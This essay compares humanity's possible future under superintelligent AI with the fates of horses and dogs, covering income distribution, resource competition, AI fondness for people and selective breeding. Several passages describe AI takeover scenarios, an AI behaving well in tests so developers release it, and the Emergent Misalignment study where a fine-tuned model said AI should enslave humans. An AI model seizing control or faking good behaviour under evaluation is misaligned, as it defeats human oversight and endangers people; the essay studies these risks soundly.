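If AI made all human work worthless but people owned the AI, they would receive what it produced. Tabarrok counts this as one of the main differences between people and horses.

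People would not all benefit equally. Restrepo expects most income to go to the owners of compute, and someone with no savings has little more claim on a data centre than a horse had on a tractor. Humanity as a whole would avoid the horse's fate if some humans owned the compute, but others could still fall into poverty.

Taxes could extend the benefits to everyone else. If output grew tenfold, a 10% tax on it would raise as much as the entire economy produces today. Restrepo suggests either paying everyone an income or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, would rather keep people in work. According to Irwin and Brown, he wants to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in care, education and public services, because workers with several offers can demand better conditions.

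Either policy needs political support, and Leontief's main reason for thinking people would fare better than horses was that people can vote. RethinkX, which is otherwise pessimistic about jobs, also stresses that people can decide who benefits from the machines. Workers have further power because governments depend on their taxes and because they can strike. Restrepo writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, while in an AGI world nobody would miss them. Laws and habits might keep elections meaningful even if strikes no longer threatened anyone, but people would be wise to secure a share of the income while their work is still needed.

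### When land for feed becomes too valuable

Lowenstein thinks humanity could share the horse's fate, including the collapse in numbers. In his account, people kept fewer horses because they had other uses for the land that fed them. If an AI has goals of its own and does not value people for themselves, it will have a strong incentive to use the resources that keep humans alive.

He argues that neither trade nor competition between several superintelligences would prevent this, and the history of horses suggests why. Trade helps people only if what they supply is worth more than the land and energy they use. Competition gave farmers more reason to replace their horses, because a farmer who kept growing oats for idle animals earned less than a neighbour who sold wheat. An AI that set aside land for people might likewise fall behind a rival that didn't, unless some of the rivals cared about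 people or had to obey rules that protected them.

All of this assumes that AI systems control the resources, as farmers controlled the land. Suppose a family lives on a plot worth $5,000 a year in rent, and an AI business would pay $50,000 a year to put solar panels there. The land is equally valuable whoever controls it, but the family's prospects differ. If the family owns the plot and the law protects its title, it can refuse the offer, or accept it and live well somewhere else. If the family rents from a human landlord, it may lose its home and need help from the state. If an AI controls the plot and answers to no one, the family may lose its home and get nothing.

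Lowenstein's argument is therefore about what happens after humans lose control. The value of land alone does not explain how they would lose it. Owners might sell their land a little at a time, or AI systems might gain enough power to ignore property law. After that, people would have to rely on being useful or liked. Lowenstein points out that many people were fond of horses, and still keep them as pets, but were not fond enough of them to go on giving them so much land.

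## Dogs: surviving because someone likes you

People gave up most of their working horses but kept some that they were fond of. Dogs have benefited much more from human affection, since people keep pet dogs even though most earn nothing and cost a good deal. If a superintelligence had no use for human work, it might still keep people because it enjoyed having them around.

### Who meant it as comfort

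In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought people would probably be better off tame than in their "present wild state", because they generally treat their own animals kindly.

Butler expected machines to be kind because they would need people to fuel them, repair them and build new ones. His tame humans are therefore closer to working horses than to pets. He saw that machines might one day reproduce without help, but thought this very remote. He ended the letter by urging readers to destroy every machine immediately. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, other people hold the comforting view, and the narrator of the passage calls the future they accept "dishonourable".

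*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in Life magazine, quoted Marvin Minsky as warning that once computers got control, people might never get it back. People would then survive at the computers' "sufferance" and, with luck, as pets. Minsky later said that Life had misquoted him, but his complaint was about a forecast in the same article that a machine would match average human intelligence within three to eight years. It doesn't settle whether he made the remark about pets. Darrach made at least one careless error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2001) attributes to Minsky the bleaker prediction that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets".

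Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more relaxed. When Liversidge (1987) asked him in *Profile of Claude Shannon* whether he could imagine being friends with a robot, Shannon said he could, and that he could picture a time when "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". Earlier in the interview, Liversidge asked whether strong chess computers depressed him, and Shannon said he was rooting for machines. A popular version combines the two answers into one quote, which TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* presents as a warning. Omni magazine published the interview in slightly different form, so the answers may have been combined there. Shannon didn't sound alarmed in either answer, and in a 1989 interview, which appears in Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, he doubted that machines "would take over".

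In 2015 the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson interviewed Elon Musk for StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk* and raised the possibility that a superintelligence would domesticate people. According to Motherboard's *Elon Musk on Superintelligent Robots*, Musk answered, "We'll be like a pet labrador if we're lucky." TweakTown printed the opposite, that people *won't* be like a pet Labrador if they are lucky. The versions differ on whether a Labrador's life is something to hope for or to escape. Either way, Musk was giving a warning, since he had just said that superintelligence might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

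Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak is the only one of the five who offered the idea simply to reassure people. Snyder (2015), in *Apple's co-founder*, reports that Wozniak had been frightened of AI but told a conference in Texas that humans would do well as its pets. IBTimes UK's *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* adds that the idea had led him to feed his own dog steak and chicken every night, following the rule "do unto others". He expected machines to look after people because they would need them, because they would be wise enough to preserve nature, and because humans were the "gods originally". None of these reasons is affection. A machine that wanted to preserve nature might treat people the way park rangers treat deer, which they cull when there are too many.

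### Being useful and being liked

From the sixteenth century, cooks in British kitchens used small dogs to turn roasting meat. The dog ran inside a wheel on the wall, and a chain connected the wheel to the spit. Cheap mechanical jacks took over the work, and by about 1900 the turnspit dog had died out. People had never kept lapdogs for work, and they went on keeping them.

Horses allow a similar test on a larger scale. The American Horse Council, a trade association, estimated in 2023 that the United States had about 6.7 million horses. Its 2017 study, which put the total at 7.2 million, gives a rough breakdown by use. Owners kept about 3.1 million for recreation, 1.2 million for racing and another 1.2 million for shows and competitions. About half a million worked, for example on ranches or for the police.

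The total is about a quarter of the 27.5 million horses and mules in the 1910 census. It is also about twice the 3.1 million that remained on farms in 1960, although the two counts cover different animals. As Americans grew richer, more of them could afford a horse to ride at weekends, so affection seems to have supported a partial recovery in numbers after the horses' work had disappeared.

It is hard to say how many of these horses are kept only because someone likes them. A racehorse is kept to race, and an owner who likes it may still sell it when it stops winning. In recent years, Americans have sent roughly 20,000 horses a year to slaughter in Canada and Mexico. Even if every recreational horse were a beloved pet, they would make up less than half of the total.

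Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the surviving horses in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on the companion site to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that losing 80% of humanity would be the worst event in human history, so the horse's survival is little comfort. They also expect a superintelligence to have no lasting use for humans, so human survival would depend on whether it cared about us.

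### What a pet depends on

For humanity to survive as dogs do, four things have to be true:

1. The AI has some preference that living humans satisfy.
2. Nothing else satisfies that preference better or more cheaply.
3. The preference lasts.
4. It covers most people and not just a small sample.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook because "humanity survives" sounds like good news for everyone. Przewalski's horse, Mongolia's wild horse, disappeared from the wild in the 1960s. Zoos saved it by breeding from about a dozen captured animals, and more than 2,000 are alive today. People who wanted the species to continue succeeded, although nearly all the wild herds had died.

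An AI that found humans interesting might be satisfied in the same way. Suppose its interest in keeping one more person falls as it acquires more of them. Let *r* be what the first person is worth to it, divided by the cost of that person's upkeep, and suppose the value of an additional person shrinks by a factor of *e*<sup>−*n*/*m*</sup> once it already has *n*. The constant *m* measures how slowly it loses interest. It will go on adding people until the next one is worth only their upkeep, which happens at

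*n* = *m* ln *r*

If *m* is 10,000 and the first person is worth a billion times their upkeep, the AI keeps about 207,000 people, or one in every 39,000 now alive. Cutting upkeep a thousandfold would save only another 69,000. An AI that gave weight to each person's own interests would have as much reason to save the eight-billionth person as the first, so it could save everyone if upkeep were low enough. For most people, the kind of concern an AI has may therefore matter more than how strong that concern is.

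The third premise is also uncertain. The American Horse Council's estimates fell from 9.2 million horses in 2005 to 6.7 million in 2023. Changes in method may explain part of the drop, but land and hay have also become more expensive, and other hobbies compete for riders' time. Pets are similarly vulnerable whenever an owner moves house or loses interest.

An AI that likes humans can rewrite itself or build a successor, and the new version might not like them. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argues that a "lazy" AI, one content with a modest amount of whatever it wants, might build a more ambitious AI to do its work, which people would then have to deal with. The reply is that an AI that truly wanted humans to live would make sure its successor wanted this too, because otherwise the successor might kill them. This works only if the AI can control what it builds, which human developers have found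 difficult.

### A better pet than people

Yudkowsky and Soares's main objection is to the second premise. They argue that far fewer real horses would be left if people could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more loving. An AI that liked something about humans could likewise design a replacement with more of that quality.

Suppose an AI enjoys conversation and values a year of talking to a person at 10 units, while the person's upkeep uses resources worth 2, for a net gain of 8. If it can build a livelier partner that is worth 12 and uses 1, it gains 11. When both need the same resources, it will choose the artificial partner, even though it likes people and can easily support them. People did something like this to wolves when they wanted an animal to live with. Over many generations they turned some wolves into dogs, which now outnumber wolves by more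 than a thousand to one.

Many owners would refuse such a swap. Someone who loves an old, deaf spaniel won't exchange it for a healthier and more affectionate one, because the attachment is to that animal rather than to its qualities. An AI attached to particular people in this way would not replace them either. But the protection may last only as long as they do. When the spaniel dies, its owner is free to choose another breed. Similarly, farmers who had kept their old horses didn't breed new ones. The next generation of people would depend on the AI's taste if the AI decided who has children, but not if people could have children without its permission.

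Some people also prefer a live dog to any imitation. Sony has sold robot dogs since 1999, and some Japanese owners have held funerals for theirs, but most people who want a dog still get a live one. This is surely partly because the robots aren't very good yet. But people may also want a companion that really feels something, and even a much better robot wouldn't satisfy them if it felt nothing. An AI might learn this preference from people. But it might also be able to build artificial minds that have feelings, and then the preference would give humans no advantage.

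### The argument over $77

Even an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could let sunlight through to Earth and lose very little energy. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers 4.54 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the sky, so the AI would give up that fraction of the energy it collects. Yudkowsky compares this to $77.18 for Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury company LVMH, which is the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune.

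Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it. He would have to want to. People couldn't rely on getting the money by chance either. If Arnault spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion payments, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things he could spend $77 on.

He is answering the narrow claim that the Solar System is so large that even an AI with no concern for people would leave Earth alone. The argument succeeds against that claim, because an indifferent AI, like an indifferent builder, won't make even a tiny sacrifice.

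In a 2023 post called "But why would the AI kill us?", Soares argued that unless a superintelligence cared about people, it would take the resources they live on. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that it might well care a little. Humans have many weak preferences, including some concern for other species, and an AI that learned from humans could pick up something similar. If sparing humanity took less than a billionth of the AI's resources, a billionth of its concern might be enough.

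Arnault's spending partly supports both men's arguments. In 2019 he and LVMH pledged €200 million towards rebuilding Notre-Dame, more than two million times the sum in Yudkowsky's example. This suggests that a rich person with a modest interest in something can be very generous to it. But the pledge was for a famous cathedral in his own country, and none of it went to the many strangers who would have liked $77.

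So the disagreement is about whether humans are more like the cathedral or the strangers. Christiano's side can say that an AI is more likely to care about humans than about a random good cause, because humans built it, wrote most of what it learned from and trained it to help them. Soares doubted that a slight concern would be aimed precisely enough. "Respect what these creatures want" can mean many things, and an AI might satisfy its own version by altering people until they wanted something convenient, or by looking after beings that were only somewhat like them. This is the replacement objection again, and it applies even if keeping humans alive would take few resources.

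Christiano still thought people were at risk. In April 2023 he estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance of a takeover that killed most people, so he thought a takeover about as likely to spare most people as to kill them. Even an AI with some concern for humans might kill many of them while seizing power. At that stage, if it were still confined to Earth, it would also have to give up far more than a billionth of its resources to leave people their land and energy, though a patient AI might accept this for what it could gain later.

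An AI that cared only slightly about people might do less for them than they hope. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive, leaving aside the energy lost in producing food. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. On Arnault's scale, the price falls from $77 to a small fraction of a cent. An AI that only barely wanted people to live could house them under artificial light and use the rest of the sunlight itself.

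No test can yet show whether an AI cares about people very slightly or not at all. In an ordinary experiment, either kind of AI would put almost any other aim ahead of people. The two would behave differently only when sparing people hardly interfered with the AI's other aims and it had nothing to fear from them. An AI might also behave well in tests for other reasons, such as wanting its developers to release it.

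### Why people like dogs

Dogs may owe much of their popularity to the human instinct to care for children. In a 1997 paper, *Why do people love their pets?*, the psychologist John Archer argued that pets trigger responses that evolved to benefit human relatives, especially infants. Puppies have the big eyes, round faces and helplessness that make people want to look after something.

Two small experiments fit this account. Miho Nagasawa and colleagues (*Science*, 2015) observed 30 owners with their dogs for half an hour and measured the oxytocin in their urine before and after. Oxytocin is a hormone involved in bonding between mothers and infants. Owners whose dogs gazed at them longest had the largest increase. Wolves raised by people rarely looked into their handlers' eyes, and the handlers showed no such increase. Luke Stoeckel and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 14 mothers while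 they looked at pictures of their own child and their own dog. Several regions involved in emotion and reward responded to both, but a region of the midbrain thought to matter for attachment responded only to the child.

Dogs have lived with people for at least 15,000 years, which gave both species time to adapt to each other. Human parental feelings did not evolve for the sake of dogs, but dogs benefited because those feelings can extend to other species and because dogs came to resemble what triggers them.

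This is mildly encouraging for humans. A strong drive to care for one kind of creature can spill over to others, so an AI with a drive to care for its users might extend it to people in general, or even to people no longer of any use. But spillover could also divert care away from humans. Parental care evolved to keep children alive, and some of it now goes to dogs. A drive that developers meant for humans could similarly end up serving something else that triggered it more strongly.

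### Could training make an AI fond of people?

An AI has no oxytocin and no infants, so any fondness for people would have to come from its training. Dogs had to rely on the feelings humans already had. The hopeful argument is that developers have more influence over an AI than dogs had over humans, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about love, friendship and duty, and developers then train them to treat people well.

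Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that training produces preferences that only resemble the intended ones. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and it did so by making sweetness pleasant. While food was scarce, a taste for sweetness led to nearly the same behaviour as a taste for energy. Once people understood chemistry, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost no energy. A chatbot that pleases its users may likewise have learned to care about them, or to seek signs of approval. The two look alike until the chatbot has the power to get approval from something easier to please.

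A 2025 experiment suggests that training can instil something broader than specific habits. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained nothing about how to treat people. Yet the retrained model gave hostile or harmful answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. It sometimes answered, for example, that AI should enslave humans.

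A natural explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that certain kinds of bad behaviour go together, so training it in one brought out the others. If kinds of good behaviour are linked in the same way, training an AI to be considerate in many small matters could give it a general concern for people. But the experiment is also a reason not to rely on that concern, since 6,000 examples on a narrow subject were enough to disturb it. The experiment also tested only what the model said, and a model can write warmly about people without having any preference that would last once it gained power over them.

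### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton proposed a different model at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He didn't think people could keep AI submissive, because a system much smarter than them could manipulate them as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with sweets. He argued that developers should instead try to give AI something like a maternal instinct, though he admitted he didn't know how.

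A mother is safer to depend on than a dog owner for two reasons. She won't exchange her baby for a more charming one, which addresses the second premise. Hinton also gave a reason to expect the preference to last, arguing that most superintelligent "mothers" would not want to remove their maternal instinct even if they could, because they would not want their children to die. Unlike a dog owner, who controls the pet for life, a good mother also wants her child to become independent.

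At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with the framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton's model does give up a lot of agency, since a baby can influence its mother by crying but doesn't decide how the household is run. Unlike a baby, humanity might also never become as capable as its caretaker.

A bigger difficulty is that maternal care evolved over millions of years in which mothers who neglected their infants left fewer descendants. No comparable process makes an AI's success depend on people's survival. Developers and customers do favour systems that seem caring, but they can select only for what they notice, and they lose even that influence once they can no longer replace the AI. A mother also puts her own child ahead of other people's, so an AI with a similar instinct might protect the company or country that built it at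 everyone else's expense.

Yudkowsky complained in 2024 that when he argued against relying on the size of the Solar System to keep humans safe, people answered that AI would love humans as parents love their children. He regards this as a separate claim that needs its own defence. Hinton thinks researchers must learn to build such love into AI rather than assume it will appear by itself, and that they should be working on it now.

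## Dogs: being bred to suit the keeper

An AI that was fond of people might still want them to be different. People have changed dogs a great deal, partly by choosing which ones breed. An AI with the same power over humans could change them in ways that suited the AI more than they suited humans.

A wild animal raised by hand can become tame, but its young are born wild. Domestication changes a population over generations as another species influences its living conditions and breeding. This influence need not be deliberate, and scientists disagree about how deliberate it was when wolves became dogs.

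### How wolves became dogs

According to one theory, wolves largely domesticated themselves. They came to human camps for scraps, and the boldest got the most food and raised the most pups. After many generations, the wolves around the camps had lost much of their fear. People then noticed that these animals warned them of strangers, and began to favour the most useful ones.

Serpell (2021) argues in *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption?* that this theory is untenable. Europe may have had fewer than 30,000 people at the height of the last ice age, and a wolf needs up to three kilograms of rich food a day to breed successfully. Recent hunter-gatherers have also been careful not to leave remains around. Wolves that have lost their fear of people are dangerous too. French archives record more than 3,000 fatal attacks between the fifteenth and twentieth centuries.

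Serpell prefers the theory that people took wolf pups and raised them as pets, as many hunter-gatherers do with young animals. Most pups would have left as adults, but the friendliest would have stayed and bred. *The human-initiated model of wolf domestication* (2023) supports this theory by drawing a comparison with Aboriginal Australians and dingoes.

The scavenging theory still has defenders. A computer model in *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection* (2025) suggests that wolves could have become dogs without people choosing which ones bred. Serpell's main objection concerns how much food lay around ice age camps, which the model can't determine.

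Recent DNA evidence has made the dates firmer. *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic* (Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) identifies dogs from 15,800 years ago in Turkey and 14,300 years ago in England. The oldest dog previously confirmed from its full genome was about 10,900 years old. The two dogs were genetically more alike than the people they lived with, so human groups had probably passed dogs to one another. Although dogs in western Eurasia have lived near wolves ever since, they have acquired almost no wolf ancestry, apart from some interbreeding in the Near East.

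In *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe*, Bergstrom, Furtwängler and colleagues found that a 14,200-year-old Swiss dog shared ancestry with later dogs worldwide. This counts against the idea that Europe's early dogs came entirely from a separate domestication. Both studies place dogs among small groups of hunters, long before towns with rubbish heaps existed. That fits the pet theory somewhat better, though neither study shows how the relationship began.

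Dogs' skulls seem to have changed later. In *The emergence and diversification of dog morphology* (2025), Allowen Evin and colleagues compared 643 skulls of dogs and their wild relatives from the past 50,000 years. They found a distinctive dog shape only from about 11,000 years ago, but other researchers see dog-like features in a 14,300-year-old jaw from Germany. According to Scientific American, the early dogs in Evin's sample already had half the skull diversity of modern ones, though none had a face as flat as a bulldog's. Much of dogs' variety is therefore far older than pedigree breeding.

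### Breeding foxes for friendliness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment to find out what happens when people breed animals only for tameness. Trut, who ran the experiment with him and took over after his death, describes the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The team started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. An experimenter regularly offered each pup food and tried to stroke it, then scored it for tameness at seven or eight months. In later years the team let only the tamest 4 or 5% of males and about 20% of females breed. They didn't train the foxes, so that any change would be genetic.

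By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked people's hands. These foxes, which the team called the elite, made up 2% of that generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut reports that the share was 18% by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth and 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations.

Geneticists predict this kind of change with the breeder's equation:

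*R* = *h*² × *S*

*S* is how far the chosen parents exceed their generation's average, *h*² is the share of the variation that offspring can inherit, and *R* is how far the offspring exceed that average. Trut's team found that about 35% of the variation in how foxes reacted to people was genetic. If tameness follows a bell curve, choosing the top 5% of males and 20% of females puts the parents about 1.7 standard deviations above average, so the next generation should be about 0.6 standard deviations tamer. Judging by the share of elite foxes, tameness actually rose about half as fast between the sixth and tenth generations, and more slowly after that. One likely reason is that the team kept bringing in foxes from other farms to avoid inbreeding.

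Some of the tame foxes also had white patches, curled tails or floppy ears, as many domestic animals do. Belyaev believed that selecting for tameness alone had produced these traits by altering genes that control development. Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, accepts this explanation and describes the founding foxes as practically wild.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, dispute both points. The founders descended from foxes that farmers on Canada's Prince Edward Island had bred since the 1880s. Those foxes were already unusually friendly, and some had white patches or floppy ears. Some of the supposed changes were also very rare:

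| Trait | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected farm foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Lord and colleagues argue that even the larger differences could be due to chance, because the populations were small. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (2021) notes that mating with outside foxes was meant to prevent this. According to *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023), the archaeologist Melinda Zeder replied that finding domestic traits in the founders can't show that such a set of traits doesn't exist. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020) calls the critics' criteria too restrictive. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does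 Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that tameness is the only trait all domestic animals clearly share, and that they share it by definition.

Both sides accept that strict selection made a population much friendlier within a few decades, and the comparison with humans depends only on that result. The founders' friendliness explains some of the speed, but humans also vary a great deal in how docile they are, so an AI would have plenty to select from. If Belyaev was right in the dispute over ears and tails, breeding people for docility could also change them in ways that nobody had chosen.

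The foxes gained little from being friendly. Most of them lived in cages, and the team sold the pelts of those it culled. When the money ran out in the late 1990s, the team cut the population from 700 to 100.

### How dogs have fared

The world has somewhere between 700 million and a billion dogs, and perhaps 200,000 to 250,000 wolves. The dog total is an extrapolation from local surveys.

By common estimates, about three-quarters of dogs roam freely, although many have owners who let them wander. Free-roaming dogs often die young. Manabi Paul and colleagues (2016) followed 364 pups born on the streets in West Bengal and found that only 19% survived to breeding age. People were responsible for 63% of the deaths. Serpell notes that many free-roaming populations would barely last if owned dogs didn't keep joining them.

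Pet dogs usually live much longer, but owners in the United States have had about four-fifths of theirs sterilised. This prevents unwanted litters and some diseases, though several studies link early sterilisation to joint disorders in large breeds. Norwegian law allows sterilisation only for specific reasons, so it isn't a necessary part of keeping dogs.

American shelters killed about 334,000 dogs in 2024, according to the ASPCA, an animal charity. That is less than 0.4% of the country's dogs and far fewer than shelters killed in the 1970s. The figure is an estimate because no national law requires shelters to report.

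Danika Bannasch and colleagues (2021) found that pedigree dogs in 227 breeds were on average as inbred as the offspring of a brother and sister. Tests at the University of Cambridge suggest that around half of pugs, French bulldogs and English bulldogs have significant trouble breathing.

It is harder to say how much worse off pedigree dogs are in general. Thomas Bellumori and colleagues (2013) studied 24 inherited disorders in more than 27,000 dogs at a Californian veterinary hospital. Ten were more common in purebred dogs, one was more common in mixed breeds, and the other 13 showed no clear difference. In a British study of almost 585,000 dogs, Kirsten McMillan and colleagues (2024) found that purebreds lived slightly longer than crossbreeds, with median lifespans of 12.7 and 12 years.

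Estimates for a single breed can also differ widely. McMillan and colleagues put the French bulldog's median lifespan at 9.8 years, while another British study in 2022 put its life expectancy at 4.5 years. The breed had recently become popular, so most French bulldogs were young, and so were those that had died. This probably made the 4.5-year estimate too low, but even 9.8 years is well below average.

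### The argument from selective breeding

What happened to these breeds suggests an argument about any population that someone else controls:

1. The keeper decides which of the kept have offspring.
2. The keeper chooses the ones with traits that it wants.
3. What the keeper wants differs from what is good for the kept.
4. The offspring inherit those traits.

Over enough generations, the kept will come to suit the keeper, and will be worse off wherever the two sets of interests conflict.

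The first premise is true of pedigree dogs but not of most dogs. Free-living dogs largely choose their own mates, and they rarely have the extreme faces or folded skin of some breeds. This supports the argument, because these exaggerated traits are rare where people have the least control over breeding.

The second premise doesn't require the keeper to plan the result, or even to want it. In *A new future for dog breeding*, Proschowsky, Arendt and colleagues (2025) suggest how some dogs' faces became so flat that they have trouble breathing. When a show judge compares similar dogs, the one with the most exaggerated features stands out and wins. Breeders then use the winner as a father, so the next generation has flatter faces, and a dog needs an even flatter one to stand out.

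Owners who love their dogs may not notice the harm. In a small study by Rowena Packer and colleagues (2012), 58% of owners whose dogs had clear signs of obstructed breathing said their dog had no breathing problem. Many seemed to think snorting was normal for the breed. An AI could similarly mistake a defect it had bred into people for a normal human trait.

The third premise is only partly true. People want dogs to be calm and friendly, which probably makes life among people easier for the dogs. A shepherd also needs a dog that can run, so breeding for work tends to protect health. But a companion dog that spends its day on a sofa can be much less healthy and still satisfy its owner.

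Some breeding also directly serves dogs' health. Breeders test for bad hips, eye diseases and harmful genes. In 2024 the Danish Kennel Club opened its registers for pugs and two kinds of bulldog to dogs from outside the registers that breathe well enough. Norway's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that breeding more cavalier King Charles spaniels from the existing stock would break the law, because the breed is so unhealthy.

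These examples show that a keeper's taste can change. But Proschowsky and colleagues find that kennel clubs' efforts have achieved very little, and much of the pressure for change has come from outside, through a television documentary, animal charities and the courts. Like Germany's wood ants, dogs depend on some humans restraining others. If one AI controlled all human breeding, people would have no such outside help.

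### Numbers, welfare and staying the same kind of creature

A large population is good for its members only if their lives are good, so the fact that dogs far outnumber wolves doesn't show that domestication was good for dogs. Chickens outnumber dogs, with more than 25 billion alive at any time, but most of them are on farms that will kill them young.

Breeding can also improve animals' welfare while changing what kind of creature they are. After 12 generations, the tame foxes had little more than half the stress hormone levels of unselected foxes, and their levels later halved again. They may well have suffered less in their cages. If an AI bred people to be content in captivity, their welfare might likewise improve, but they would have lost part of what made their ancestors want to leave.

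Breeding may not remove every need that captivity frustrates. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025) reports that domestic pigs still want to build nests and hens still want to perch and bathe in dust. When researchers bred the hen's wild ancestor to be less afraid of people, the calmer birds wanted to dust-bathe as much as before. Humans bred to be docile might accept their keeper and still feel miserable without privacy or something useful to do.

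Someone who cares only about welfare could welcome an AI's redesign of humanity if it made all our descendants happy, but someone who thinks humanity should decide what it becomes could still object. The descendants' approval wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the AI could have bred them to approve.

### If an AI bred people

*Are we the Wolves now?*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which a superintelligence breeds humans instead of killing them. The superintelligence might favour people who are obedient or placid, make human bodies smaller to save resources, or divide humanity into castes with different mental talents, as breeders gave some dogs a better sense of smell. The post raises the question of whether this would even be bad if it also removed genetic disease and most suffering.

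The scenario assumes that the AI wants to keep humans. Of all the features of the dog case, it depends most on control of reproduction. An AI that only advised people on partners would have much less effect than one that decided who could have children. Suppose the advice made the average parent 0.05 standard deviations more docile than the average person, and docility were as heritable as tameness in foxes. By the breeder's equation, a shift of one standard deviation would take 57 generations, or about 1,400 years. Selection as strict as Trut's could in theory produce the same shift in under two generations.

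Even strict breeding would be slow in humans, because a fox can breed at one year old and a human generation lasts about 25 years. Assuming three years for a generation of dogs, the animal examples translate roughly as follows:

| Change | Generations | Equivalent time for humans |
|---|---|---|
| 18% of fox pups are elite | 10 | 250 years |
| 70 to 80% of foxes are elite | 30–35 | 750–875 years |
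| Dog breeding since the first documented show, in 1859 | about 55 | 1,400 years |
| Dogs since the oldest one confirmed by its genome | about 5,300 | 130,000 years |

A superintelligence might be patient enough for the shorter programmes, or it might find a way to avoid the wait. The LessWrong post mentions gene editing, artificial wombs and making eggs and sperm in a laboratory, which could allow several rounds of selection without anyone growing up in between. Editing for docility would be harder than fixing a disease caused by one gene, because temperament depends on very many genes, but a superintelligence might manage it.

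These methods don't require many generations, but the AI would still need to control reproduction. Unlike wolves, people would know what was happening, and many would resist. An AI would therefore need to have taken power already, or to persuade parents that each change was good for their child. A commenter on the post points out that an AI could also shape people's behaviour through rewards and punishments, which works within a lifetime and needs no control over births.

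### If people chose comfort

People could also become like dogs without any AI taking over. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, the computer scientist Matt Jones (2026) describes domestication as happening through comfort. He accepts the theory that wolves came to people's fires for warmth and scraps, and asks where "the campfires of AI" are and who is choosing to sit beside them.

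In what Jones calls a "Dog AI Life", AI systems order the groceries, detect illness before symptoms appear and arrange a person's social life. People are safe and comfortable but gradually stop providing for themselves. In a "Cat AI Life", AI helps without supervising, and people can refuse its help or leave, like a cat that goes out through its flap to hunt at night. Jones already sees this choice in technology for old age. Some systems monitor older people at home and call for help when something seems wrong. His team at Swansea University instead worked with older people on a system that showed them data about their own home life, for example as heat maps or stories, so that they could interpret it themselves.

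The blogger Trevor Klee sees a similar future in his own dog, Jasper, who can't open a door or turn on a tap and contributes nothing to the household. Klee thinks Jasper has a good life. He worries that his children will live equally well in a world that they don't understand and that doesn't need them.

This kind of dependence doesn't require controlled breeding or many generations. A person can forget how to navigate within a few years of relying on a phone. But losing a skill is more like taming than domestication, because the next generation is born as capable of learning it as the last. Dependence becomes hard to reverse when nobody is left to teach the skill, or when people can no longer run the systems that feed them. Several of Trut's foxes escaped from the farm, but all of them came back within days, and she thought they probably couldn't have survived in the wild.

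The history of wolves supports Jones's warning only if the scavenging theory is right. In that case, each wolf that approached a camp got a meal, and none could foresee that people would breed some of its descendants into pugs. If people instead took pups from their dens, the wolves never chose comfort, and the history is closer to a takeover. People could still drift into dependence on AI, but the evidence for that would have to come from how they use it.

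Cats have lived with people for thousands of years but, unlike dogs, have mostly chosen their own mates. Lord and colleagues report that cats' skulls are indistinguishable in shape from those of African wildcats. Living beside a stronger species therefore need not change an animal much if that species doesn't control its breeding. A cat can leave an owner it dislikes because it can still catch its own food, so people who wanted a cat's life with AI would need to keep some ability to support themselves, even when AI could do everything for them more cheaply.

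## Dogs: whether a well-treated pet is free

The philosopher Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that humanity would be unfree even if its AI keeper stayed fond of people, looked after every one of them, and let them choose their own partners and have their own children.

Many researchers worry about how to make a superintelligence "friendly", meaning that it stays sympathetic to humans and goes on taking account of their interests. Sparrow thinks that success would only deliver the future in Minsky's remark, in which lucky humans survive as pets. His argument has three premises:

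1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. One party dominates another if it can interfere at will in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does.
3. A superintelligence could interfere at will in human choices, however friendly it was.

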